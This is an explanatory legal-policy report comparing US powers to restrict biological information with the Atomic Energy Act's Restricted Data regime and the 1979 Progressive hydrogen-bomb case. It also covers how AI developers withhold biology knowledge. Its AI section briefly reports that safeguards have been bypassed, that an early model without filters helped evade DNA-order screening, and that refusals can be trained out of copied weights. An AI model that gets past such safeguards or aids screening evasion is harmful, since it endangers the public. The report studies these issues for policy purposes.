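# Government power to restrict biological information, compared with nuclear Restricted Data

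## The ways a government can restrict information

In the United States, the strictest restriction on technical information that could help someone build weapons is the Atomic Energy Act's category of Restricted Data. It covers information on nuclear weapons, on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on using that material for energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from its creation, whoever creates it, unless the government declassifies it.

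Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. American law controls dangerous organisms, attaches conditions to research money and limits exports, but a biologist who uses private funds and finds a way to make a virus more dangerous can usually publish the result. For decades this gap mattered mainly to universities and journal editors. It now matters to AI companies too, because chatbots can answer virology questions that once required a specialist, and a government worried about those answers must work out what it can lawfully do about them.

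### Seven legal tools

The US government has seven main tools for keeping information from spreading. Ranked roughly from most to least forceful, they are classification, a ban on private disclosure, licensing before release, punishment after the fact, export control, conditions on funding, and voluntary agreement.

Classification is an official decision that information is secret. It normally covers only what the government owns, produces or controls, so it binds officials, soldiers, contractors and scientists who agree to do secret work. In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which made classification the proper way to control the results of federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied science that researchers ordinarily publish. An agency had to decide whether a project needed secrecy before awarding the money. If it decided against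 secrecy, the results stayed unrestricted unless a statute provided otherwise. Some universities refuse to do any classified research. *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, a 2006 Congressional Research Service report, gives Duke University as an example.

A ban on private disclosure applies even to people who never agreed to keep the information secret. The United States has such a ban for Restricted Data, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it covers even information that a private party developed without federal aid. In 1979 a court relied on the Atomic Energy Act to stop The Progressive, a political magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

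Licensing before release does not ban a subject, but it requires speakers to get permission before they publish. An official compares the text with a standard and approves or rejects it. Courts tolerate licences for businesses and professions where the aim is health or safety. They reject a licence to speak if the official who grants it has no narrow, objective and definite criteria to follow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024). A rule that developers must submit each new AI model to an agency and wait for approval would be a form of licensing.

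A government can punish speech after it occurs, as it does with fraud, defamation and threats of violence. American judges accept this more readily than a ban in advance, partly because the accused gets a hearing before any penalty. Punishing someone for publishing a dangerous laboratory method does not take the method back from readers, so the law can protect the public only by deterring publication. A vaguely worded law can deter too much, because people who cannot tell what it prohibits also avoid saying things that are lawful.

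Export controls restrict the transfer of goods and know-how to foreigners. The Commerce Department handles technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department handles military technology. The rules also apply to conversations inside the United States, because the law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". In the 1980s the Defense Department removed papers from a scientific convention because foreigners who could not get licences would be in the audience. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the controls do not cover information already available to the public.

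Within those limits, the tool can work very quickly. On June 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from two of its models. The company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass one model's safeguards, which had been demonstrated on software flaws, not biology. By July 1 the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, still without explaining them, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

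Conditions on funding bind only those who take the money, so a laboratory or AI company that relies on private capital can decline them. Some agencies have put clauses in research contracts that let them review results before publication. Two university associations counted 103 such clauses in contracts that a sample of 20 universities received over six months, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology turned contracts down because of them. More recently, on November 5, 2026, the White House told everyone who receives federal life-sciences money to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, a policy that the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes. It governs purchases rather than publications, but it also works through conditions on funding. Under the Constitution, the government may choose what it pays for, but it may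 not use its money to control what recipients say outside the programme it funds.

Voluntary agreements to withhold information have sometimes worked, although they have no legal force. Before the United States entered the Second World War, physicists in the private sector stopped publishing on nuclear fission for fear of helping Germany's bomb project, and a committee of the national scientific academies later secured the cooperation of journals. In 2003, 32 editors of leading journals issued a policy statement on publishing research that others could misuse. Voluntary restraint works only while everyone with the knowledge cooperates. Officials cannot use threats to make up for missing cooperation, because the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US Constitution, also forbids them to coerce one private party into suppressing another's speech.

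### Prior restraint, content-based rules and strict scrutiny

The First Amendment limits the government's power over private speech but mostly doesn't bind private companies. An AI developer that decides on its own to block a topic therefore raises no constitutional question, while a government order to block the same topic may well raise one.

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. Maryland once required cinemas to get a state board's approval before showing a film. A court order against publication is also a prior restraint. Judges start from a heavy presumption that a prior restraint is invalid, partly because the First Amendment's framers had in mind the English licensing laws of the 16th and 17th centuries, under which the Crown decided who could print and what they could print. In 1971 the Supreme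 Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified study of the Vietnam War. But the presumption can be overcome, as it was in the 1979 order against The Progressive.

A content-based rule applies to speech because of its subject or message. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* (2023) illustrates this with two rules about signs. One town restricted "political" signs more tightly than "ideological" ones, and the Supreme Court held that this rule was content-based because an inspector had to sort signs by topic. Another city was stricter with signs that advertised something at a different location. An inspector had to read those signs too, but the rule depended on where a sign stood, so it counted as neutral. A rule about virology looks much more like the first rule than the second.

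A content-based rule must usually pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling aim and has chosen the least restrictive means of reaching it. In 1996, for example, Congress ordered cable operators to scramble sexual channels completely or show them only late at night, so that children would not see them. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 2000 because operators could instead block the channels for any household that asked, which would protect children and leave other adults free to watch. National security counts as a compelling aim, but the government rarely wins under this test, often because it has not chosen the least restrictive means.

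However, restrictions on advertising and some other rules face an easier test. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes certain websites with sexual content check their users' ages. The Court accepted that the law burdened adults' speech but applied a less demanding standard than it had used for a similar federal law in 2004 (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, 2025). A court's choice of test can therefore affect whether a restriction survives.

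### Where an AI system can withhold knowledge

An AI system withholds knowledge if it was never trained on that knowledge, refuses to provide it, or provides it only to approved users. A developer can make a system withhold knowledge at four points, and a government that wanted to require this would have to target one or more of them.

The earliest point of restriction is the choice of training data. A language model learns from an enormous body of text, and the developer can leave out, for example, papers on how to make viruses spread more easily. This restricts honest virologists as much as anyone else. It is also incomplete, because a model with a search tool can look up what was left out, and Bloomfield and colleagues point out that even a model trained entirely on public data can combine it into insights that go beyond any individual source.

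A developer can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model through unlearning, which means training it further until it no longer produces certain material. But dangerous virology shares most of its content with ordinary virology, and a model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain the information needed to produce one.

Refusals are a behaviour trained into an AI model itself, whereas a filter is a second program, often called a classifier, that checks questions and answers and blocks some of them. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, describes tests of OpenAI's newest flagship model before its release in November 2026, with different layers of protection switched on and off. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading the safety screening of DNA orders. Versions with the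 full set of protections refused every time. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated version that also refused with the filters off.

Filters also hinder biologists by mistakenly blocking harmless questions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its public model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 because so many of them were mistakes of this kind, but that it still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

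Finally, a developer can limit who gets access. Anthropic sells one model under two names. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while Claude Mythos has looser ones and is available by application to organisations in biomedical research. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the latest version of this arrangement. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for the life sciences, lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards.

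All of these measures depend on the developer keeping control of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so the protections around the model, not a lack of knowledge in it, keep the public from the fuller biology answers. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it on their own computers without the developer's filters and customer checks, and can train the refusals away. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions of the two models therefore includes security against theft of the weights among the company's biological protections. Some developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. A copy does keep the effects of the developer's training choices, such as leaving data out, removing knowledge later or teaching the model to refuse, but a skilled user can try to undo each of these with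 further training.

### What developers have disclosed about biology

Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. That December, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that the models probably did not yet have the critical skills for making a weapon but might soon.

Anthropic's disclosure of September 2026 goes further. In the summary, the company judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. In the body, however, it finds the point difficult to settle with full confidence and treats the model "conservatively" as having that ability. It does not think the model can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon.

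The test results behind this judgement are mixed. On a virology test that includes images, the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. Anthropic also had five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Yet biologists who tested whether the model could help with weapons gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it would save an expert meaningful time. They found errors of scale and guessed figures. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. This is somewhat reassuring, because the warning is about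 people with only basic training.

There are other reasons for caution. Someone still has to make and test an AI system's designs, and the Congressional Research Service notes that many may not work. The Service also describes a September 2026 Anthropic report on people who had bypassed the company's biological safeguards. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm.

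So far, companies have largely made the decisions themselves. Congress has passed no law that gives an agency broad authority over AI in biology. Anthropic at first judged its Mythos-class model too disruptive for any existing safeguards and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later it released a public version with blocks on sensitive biology, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports, and two months after that it loosened the blocks. Each step may have been sensible, but no statute required the blocks or would have prevented their removal. Whether a government could replace that discretion with a legal duty depends on which of the seven tools it may lawfully use for biology.

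## How the Atomic Energy Act makes information secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act contains the only American ban on private disclosure that takes effect without an official decision, according to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter in a longer work on government secrecy. The Act has five elements that biology law can be compared with:

1. It defines secret information by subject.
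2. It makes the information secret from the moment of creation.
3. It reaches information that private people produce.
4. It makes disclosure a crime.
5. It lets the government ask a court for an injunction, an order that stops a disclosure in advance.

The reach over private information is the most disputed element, because Congress never stated it in plain words.

### The statute step by step

The definition of Restricted Data, in section 2014(y) of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, covers "all data" on atomic weapons, special nuclear material and energy from that material. It doesn't require that disclosure be harmful, and it doesn't mention who produced or owns the data. Read literally, it covers even a student's trivial calculation about a bomb.

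Information leaves the category only when officials release it. The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* aims to control Restricted Data for national defence and to encourage the exchange of ideas that science and industry need, and these aims can conflict. The next section, 2162, requires officials to review the data continuously and declassify whatever they can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The text still assigns this job to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that Congress created in 1946, but the Energy Department now does it. For data mainly about the military use of weapons, the Energy and Defense Departments must agree on publication, and the president settles any disagreement.

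Declassification usually applies to a whole subject. In 1956 the Commission's general manager, K. E. Fields, explained that once the Commission had released a subject, later discoveries in it were no longer born secret. The Department of Energy's *Classification Policy Study* (1993), which a contractor completed in July 1992, gives the example of extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The government had declassified that technology without reservations, so it could not have classified a cheap new method, even one of great value to a country seeking a bomb. The government issued regulations in 1998 to close this gap. Quist reports that they allow officials to classify new information in a declassified subject if it has not already spread widely.

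The secrecy has no expiry date. A 1953 House bill to revise the law would have ended secrecy after three years unless officials made a new finding that it was necessary, but Congress did not enact that clause. In 1979 the Energy Department reviewed 25 patent applications from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and concluded that all of them still contained Restricted Data. Officials had kept the applications in sealed packages for nearly 35 years.

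Section 2274, the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, makes disclosure a crime. It applies to anyone who has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and communicates it to any other person. There are two versions of the offence:

| State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage | Life imprisonment, a fine of $100,000, or both |
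| Reason to believe that someone will use the data in either of those ways | Ten years' imprisonment, a fine of $50,000, or both |

Attempts and conspiracies are also crimes. Until 1969, the intentional offense could carry the death penalty. The lesser offense is more of a concern for scientists and journalists, because even if they intend no harm, they may have reason to believe that a foreign government will use what they publish.

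This section is narrower than the phrase "born secret" suggests. A person who discloses Restricted Data with neither state of mind does not commit this crime. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), Energy Department witnesses told Congress that no statute prohibits merely possessing the data, and that private researchers who have never had access to government secrets need not submit their work for clearance. A physicist who works out a weapon design at home can therefore keep it in a notebook, but takes a legal risk by showing it to someone.

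The Act is less clear about whether publishing the data counts as showing it to someone. The section covers anyone who "communicates, transmits, or discloses" the data but does not mention publishing. In 1973 the legal scholars Edgar and Schmidt searched the Act's long legislative history and found nothing that answered the question.

Section 2280 of the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction if the department judges that someone has violated the Act or is about to. The court may grant a temporary or permanent injunction once the department has shown that a violation has occurred or is coming. This power applies to violations of any provision of the Act, including its rules on nuclear materials and facilities, and the section contains no special safeguards for speech.

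### From voluntary silence to statute

Physicists took more than a year to arrange their voluntary silence on fission. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, Leo Szilard, a refugee scientist at Columbia University, tried to persuade American, British and French colleagues to withhold their results. The attempt failed in 1939, partly because of poor communication with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research. In April 1940 an admiral observing a government committee on uranium suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they saw fit, since the government would do nothing. By June the physicist Gregory Breit had set up a committee to review papers before publication. Withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates, so authors did not lose credit for their discoveries.

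Withholding papers probably slowed Germany's nuclear research. One withheld paper reported measurements showing that graphite would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Quist recounts that German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But the withholding also led the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov to urge work on a Soviet bomb. Early in 1942 he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists no longer appeared in the journals, concluded that their research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin.

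The Manhattan Project then replaced voluntary restraint with military secrecy. Workers learned only what they needed for their own tasks, and even the project's existence was secret. When the war ended, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep.

Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have kept relatively little information secret. It separated "basic scientific" information, which anyone could circulate, from "related technical" information, which the government could restrict under the existing Espionage Act. The senators found the line hard to draw, and early in 1946 they also learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. They dropped the distinction, changed the section's title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information", and created the category of Restricted Data. The change partly reflected the existing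 situation, in which nearly all the information was already secret and the new Commission would have to release it piece by piece. Yet the Senate committee admitted in its report that other nations would discover the same facts and that the protection would weaken every day.

The 1954 Act, which replaced the 1946 one, kept this structure but made release easier. Private companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could declassify data only if publication would not "adversely affect" national defence. The 1954 Act changed the test to "undue risk", which allowed officials to accept some danger in exchange for a benefit. Congress also added "design" to the part of the definition on weapons. It let officials move data on the military use of weapons, such as how many there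 were and where they were kept, into a less tightly controlled category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name.

Critics thought the 1954 changes did not go far enough. Oscar Ruebhausen, a New York lawyer, had already proposed in 1953 that atomic data be "born free" unless it fell into a specific category such as weapons. In 1956 an expert panel on the peaceful uses of atomic energy also recommended limiting the born-secret rule to weapons. The Commission objected that this would shift decisions about secrecy from a civilian agency to the military. It declassified much of the reactor technology over time, but the statutory definition of Restricted Data still includes energy production.

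### Whether the Act covers private work

The case for covering private work rests mainly on the words "all data", with some support from the Act's history. In 1946 Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, warned senators that the Espionage Act did not stop people from passing on militarily valuable information discovered by private persons. A year later the Attorney General advised the Commission that Congress had apparently meant to cover atomic research "whether under government sponsorship or otherwise". But he was not certain, and suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by adding words such as "whatever the source or origin". The Commission forwarded his letter to the congressional committee in charge, which took no action.

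For more than a decade the Commission avoided the problem. Companies that wanted government data had to sign a contract or accept a permit, and the Commission wrote its secrecy rules into both. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, described what happened next in a study for the House Committee on Government Operations. In 1960 several American companies became interested in the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium and could run in small, easily hidden plants. A company that did its own research and wanted nothing from the government had no reason to accept the Commission's terms. The Commission first stretched its permit rules to cover such companies. Its staff then drafted a regulation, Part 26, that would require anyone who produced Restricted Data privately to get permission to share it.

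In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, objected that the Act might not authorise control over private research. He argued that Congress would have expressly mentioned so drastic a step. He also read the Act's main provisions on access as limits on the Commission and the people who dealt with it. Franklin Parks, a lawyer for the Commission, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit". But he answered that Congress had written the law to protect the secret of the bomb, so its provisions had to be read together and in light of that purpose.

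The Justice Department eventually accepted a version that left out references to criminal penalties. But when the Commission published it in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called the definition "fragile support" for so large a limit on private rights and said the regulation would violate the First Amendment. The Commission revised the text several times and considered it again in January 1969, but never adopted it.

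The Commission had the stronger textual argument, since "all" has no obvious exception for private work. Congress had also known of this reading since 1947 and had not rejected it. But the bar association replied persuasively that important private research began only after Congress had passed both Acts, so legislators had never clearly faced the question. Judges could reasonably want more than one broad word before letting the government control what a private scientist may say.

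### How often the government has used the power

While that question remained open, officials mostly relied on requests. In March 1950 the Commission asked the magazine Scientific American to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop the private centrifuge research they had permits for, and they did.

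The same difficulty arose with lasers in late 1969, when KMS Industries, a Michigan research company, consulted the Commission about using them to produce controlled fusion. This work could also help in designing hydrogen bombs. With Part 26 abandoned, the Commission went back to "no-fund contracts", in which a company accepted secrecy rules although the government paid it nothing. Keith Brueckner, a physicist at a KMS company, applied for a patent on fusion fuel pellets, and the application was under a secrecy order for four years before officials declassified it in 1974.

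In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate supervised by the physicist Freeman Dyson, used publicly available documents to write a paper on how to build a plutonium bomb. It was the most famous private bomb design of the period. Popular accounts often add that the FBI seized the paper or that the government classified it, but these details are disputed, as is whether the bomb would have worked. Phillips, who later wrote a book about the affair, was not prosecuted, so his case is better evidence of what a student could learn from public documents than of how the Act works.

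Patent records suggest that the government used its power over private work more often than these well-known episodes imply. A separate law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets an agency have the Patent Office order that an application be kept secret. In 1980 the Energy Department was sponsoring 76 of these orders on privately owned applications, and it said that all the applications contained Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act helps the department find this work, because anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must either apply for a patent or report the invention to the department.

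Litigation has been much rarer. The government has gone to court to stop private parties from publishing Restricted Data only in 1979, in the case of The Progressive and a related dispute over a letter.

### Two reviews and a new use

That litigation led the House committee to examine the whole subject. Its 1980 report contains formal findings on secret patents and cryptography, but none on Restricted Data, because the committee was still waiting for documents from the Progressive case. The committee was nevertheless sceptical, and warned that the Energy Department could be left with a "virtually unenforceable" Act if the Justice Department chose not to prosecute anyone. Representative Paul McCloskey asked an Energy Department lawyer whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself, and the lawyer replied that this "may very well be true". The department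 still maintained that the born-secret rule was as vital in an age of nuclear proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the war.

The 1992 study for the Department of Energy drew on more than 200 interviews and considered government and private information separately, which earlier debates had often failed to do. It supported keeping the born-secret rule for the government's own information, because the rule protects a new technology before anyone understands its significance. But it concluded that control over private Restricted Data was "no longer useful", since officials rarely used the power, its constitutionality was in doubt, and its deterrent effect was questionable. The simplest remedy would be to replace "all" with "government" in the definition of Restricted Data.

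The study gave two practical reasons why the country could do without the power. An amateur's bomb design was unlikely to be complete or correct. A serious private project would be large, and its sponsors would want to sell their product to the government or operate under a government licence, so officials could control it in other ways. The second argument is persuasive for uranium enrichment because nuclear work is large and expensive, but it would be much weaker for a discovery that a small laboratory could make and use.

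Some of the people interviewed, however, thought the power could still be valuable for isotope separation, which includes uranium enrichment, and according to the study, the government had successfully controlled private information in several such cases. Without the power, the department would also lose whatever deterrent it had against people who published weapons information as a public service. When the department released the study in 1993, it had not decided whether to adopt the study's recommendation. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* definition still covers "all data".

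The Department of Energy kept the power to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data but made it harder to use. Under its 1998 regulations, only the secretary or deputy secretary may classify such information, and must do so personally and in writing. This rule is hard to reconcile with the Act, because information that is secret from its creation should not need an official to classify it. In practice, though, the rule gives private researchers something closer to the individual decision that ordinary classification requires.

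In the first such decision, on June 26, 2001, the secretary determined that certain privately generated information about SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation) was Restricted Data. An Australian company had developed the process, which can enrich uranium. The study had recommended abandoning the power nine years earlier, but supporters of the power had thought it might still be worth having in this field.

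## The Progressive case of 1979

No court had to decide whether the government could use the category of Restricted Data to stop a publisher until March 1979, more than 30 years after Congress created the category. That month the Carter administration sued The Progressive, a monthly magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, over an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article was 3,350 words long, according to Time. The government won an injunction, kept it for almost six months and dropped the case after a newspaper published much the same information.

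### How the article reached a judge

Howard Morland, the author, was a freelance writer who wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons. Morland (2005) later told a law school symposium that he had begun because he wanted a model bomb to make the subject real to the environmental activists he lectured to. He compared encyclopedia articles and interviewed five prominent scientists, but found none who both knew the secret and was willing to help. The Progressive then gave him an assignment and $500 for travel, and he took the public tours of six of the seven factories that made parts for the bomb. A chance remark by a Manhattan Project veteran helped him fit the pieces together. The government never argued that he had stolen anything or seen classified papers.

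The magazine itself brought the article to the government's attention. According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the article to the Energy Department on February 27 and asked it to check the technical details. Two officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data, and on March 2 one of them offered to help rewrite that portion so the magazine could publish the rest. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8. Warren issued a temporary restraining order the next day. *The Holocaust Bomb* (Morland, 1999) reports that he had not yet read the article and remarked that he would think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda.

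At the full hearing on March 26, Warren tried to avoid ruling. He offered to appoint five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two media representatives, who would have ten days to settle what the magazine should cut. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a newspaper report from that week, described the offer as a failed last-minute plea for voluntary censorship. That afternoon Warren issued a preliminary injunction, to last until a trial. To his knowledge, it was the first order of its kind against a publication in American history.

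### Whether public facts can add up to a secret

The magazine's main defence was that Morland's information was already public. The government replied that it could restrict even public information if someone combined it into something that would cause direct and irreparable harm. On this view, the combination can be more dangerous than the separate facts, because it saves the reader the work of finding the relevant facts, discarding the wrong ones and seeing how the rest fit together.

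Warren mostly agreed. He found that some of the Restricted Data had appeared in scattered sources, but that nobody had publicly given a correct description of the type of design used in American weapons. He relied heavily on a sworn statement by Hans Bethe, the physicist whose own article the government had cut in 1950. Bethe did not believe that scientists outside the weapons programme knew the concepts Morland described. Warren also stressed the skill that Morland's article had required. He compared Morland to G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. Very few of the magazine's readers could have done that calculation.

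Warren found that the article contained at least one vital concept that had never appeared in the public literature, so he didn't have to decide whether the government could ban an article made up entirely of published facts. His ruling was still far-reaching. Morland had worked out the unpublished concept himself, so the injunction covered a conclusion that a private person had reached by reasoning from lawful sources. The House Committee on Government Operations concluded that the deciding factor was how Morland had compiled and analysed his information, rather than the individual pieces, but Warren's finding of an unpublished concept makes the ruling narrower than that conclusion suggests.

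James Goodale, a lawyer and New York Times Company executive, had attacked the synthesis argument three days before the hearing. In *'Born Classified'*, Goodale (1979) pointed out that all invention combines facts in the public domain, so the argument would let the government claim any new idea in the field. He thought the government could also have used it to stop the Princeton student John Aristotle Phillips from publishing his bomb paper. The magazine's lawyers cited the case of Heine, who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany from magazines, catalogues, conversations and exhibits at the New York World's Fair. In 1945 an appeals court overturned his espionage conviction because anyone willing to make the effort could lawfully have collected the same material.

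The government had its own precedents, but they fit the case poorly. In one, a researcher wanted the Justice Department to release names it had deleted from files on the assassination of Martin Luther King, and argued that he could already identify many of them. The judge answered that an expert's ability to piece together a fact does not make the fact public. That is a sensible reason for officials to withhold a file, but a much weaker one for stopping the expert from publishing his own deductions.

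The synthesis argument correctly describes how people learn, but it has no obvious limit as a legal rule, because the danger comes from the writer's skill rather than from any particular fact that an official could list in advance. The same problem would arise with a virology review article or an AI model that combines published findings into something new.

### Troop movements and hydrogen bombs

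Even if the article contained a secret, Warren needed a constitutional basis for a prior restraint. He found it in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper, and a county attorney had used it against The Saturday Press, a Minneapolis paper that accused the police chief of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper. But Chief Justice Hughes added that the protection had limits, and that nobody would question that a government at war might stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of troops.

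Warren acknowledged that this exception was extremely narrow but held that Morland's article fell within it. He reasoned that machines and bombs had largely replaced foot soldiers since 1931 and that a nuclear war could begin without warning, which made technical information about the hydrogen bomb comparable to the location of troops.

The comparison with revealing ship sailings in wartime is strained. The country was not at war in 1979, and an enemy who learns when a ship sails can sink it that week. A government that read Morland's article would still need what Warren called a "large, sophisticated industrial capability" and a team of gifted scientists. He wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but he worried that it might help a medium-sized country avoid some failed approaches and get the bomb sooner. His example was French physicists of the late 1930s, who left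 an apparently elementary idea out of their equation for a chain reaction, an oversight that no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. This is good evidence that one idea can save a rival a great deal of time, but the harm from the article would come years after publication and would depend on many decisions by other people.

### The Pentagon Papers test

The magazine relied on the more recent Pentagon Papers case, in which the government had tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing a classified history of decisions on Vietnam. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three, in a short unsigned opinion, that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justification. All nine justices also wrote separately, so lawyers have to look for the test in the individual opinions.

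The usual test for a prior restraint comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in *New York Times Co. v. United States*. Stewart believed that the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people." Justice William Brennan's test was stricter. He wrote that even if modern weapons could justify suppressing, in peacetime, information that would set off a nuclear war, the government would have to prove that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause a catastrophe of that kind. Proof that publication "could" or "might" do harm was not enough.

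Warren said that the government had met Stewart's test, but he applied a weaker one. He found that the article "could" materially shorten some countries' path to a hydrogen bomb, and his legal conclusions refer to a "likelihood" of injury, whereas Stewart had required near certainty. He did not discuss Brennan's passage on nuclear war. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer for the press, told the House committee that it was constitutionally unacceptable to excuse the government from proving that the harm would surely follow. The best answer to Abrams is that a judge who waits for certainty will always be too late, because nobody can restore secrecy after publication. But this shows only that the damage would be irreparable, not that it would be immediate or sure.

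Warren gave three reasons for treating The Progressive differently from the newspapers. He correctly noted that the Pentagon Papers were historical, covering events 3 to 20 years old, while Morland's article described how a current weapon worked. He also said the government had shown little risk in 1971 beyond embarrassment, which understated the risk the justices had accepted. Justice Byron White was confident that publishing the most sensitive documents would do "substantial damage to public interests", but he still voted to allow it.

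Warren thought the "most vital difference" was that Congress had passed a specific statute. White had voted for the newspapers "at least in the absence of" a clear and suitably limited authorisation from Congress, and Justice Thurgood Marshall had emphasised that Congress had twice refused to give the president that power. In 1979 the government could cite a law that made it a crime to disclose Restricted Data and allowed courts to issue injunctions. Its lawyers argued that Congress had already weighed the danger and that judges should respect its conclusion.

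Goodale and the magazine's lawyers argued that the statute banned communicating the data but not publishing it. The Espionage Act uses similar language, and the trial judge in the Pentagon Papers case had decided that "communicate" in that Act did not include publication, partly because Congress had used "publish" elsewhere in it. The magazine's lawyers also argued that a statute covering "all data" on a subject, whatever its origin, could not be called limited. Warren answered both points very briefly. He was "convinced" that the statute's wording covered a magazine, and he found the statute neither vague nor too broad as applied to this case. He should have explained this more fully, because the statute was the clearest difference between his case and the one the Supreme Court had decided.

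### The disparity of risk

Warren relied less on these precedents than on comparing two possible mistakes. If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct him. A wrong ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could undo. He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He added that the ban would deprive the public of little, because people could debate nuclear policy without knowing how to build a hydrogen bomb.

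Warren's argument is serious, and most people who worry about engineered pandemics reason similarly, but he compared the worst outcomes without considering how likely each was. The ban would certainly restrict speech, whereas annihilation required another country to read the article, build the bomb sooner because of it and then start a war that would not otherwise have happened. If a judge may ignore those steps, the government can win any case in which the imagined disaster is large enough.

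He also underestimated the public value of the details. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told the court that publication would benefit the country by showing that its security did not come from an "oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy". Morland claimed that an outsider could work out the secret, which is hard to prove without including it. He also believed that secrecy gave weapons designers a monopoly on the debate, since they could dismiss anyone who did not know how the bomb worked.

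Later events supported the magazine more than the government's witnesses. Morland pointed out that, more than two decades after publication, the same five countries were still the only acknowledged thermonuclear powers. The physicist Freeman Dyson had at first told him that millions of people would suffer, but wrote in 1984 that the end of the secret had probably helped to stop the spread of the bomb. These observations are only suggestive. India claimed a thermonuclear test in 1998 and North Korea claimed one in 2017, although there is no sign that either learned anything from The Progressive.

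### The secret gets out

While the injunction was in force, evidence emerged that some of the information it covered was already public. In May, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a government weapons report on an open shelf in the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Officials had declassified that report and another by mistake, and both had been available for several years. The government conceded that one of them revealed all three concepts it described as the essential secret. A Milwaukee newspaper and a magazine called Fusion had also printed articles on the subject. The Progressive asked Warren to lift the injunction.

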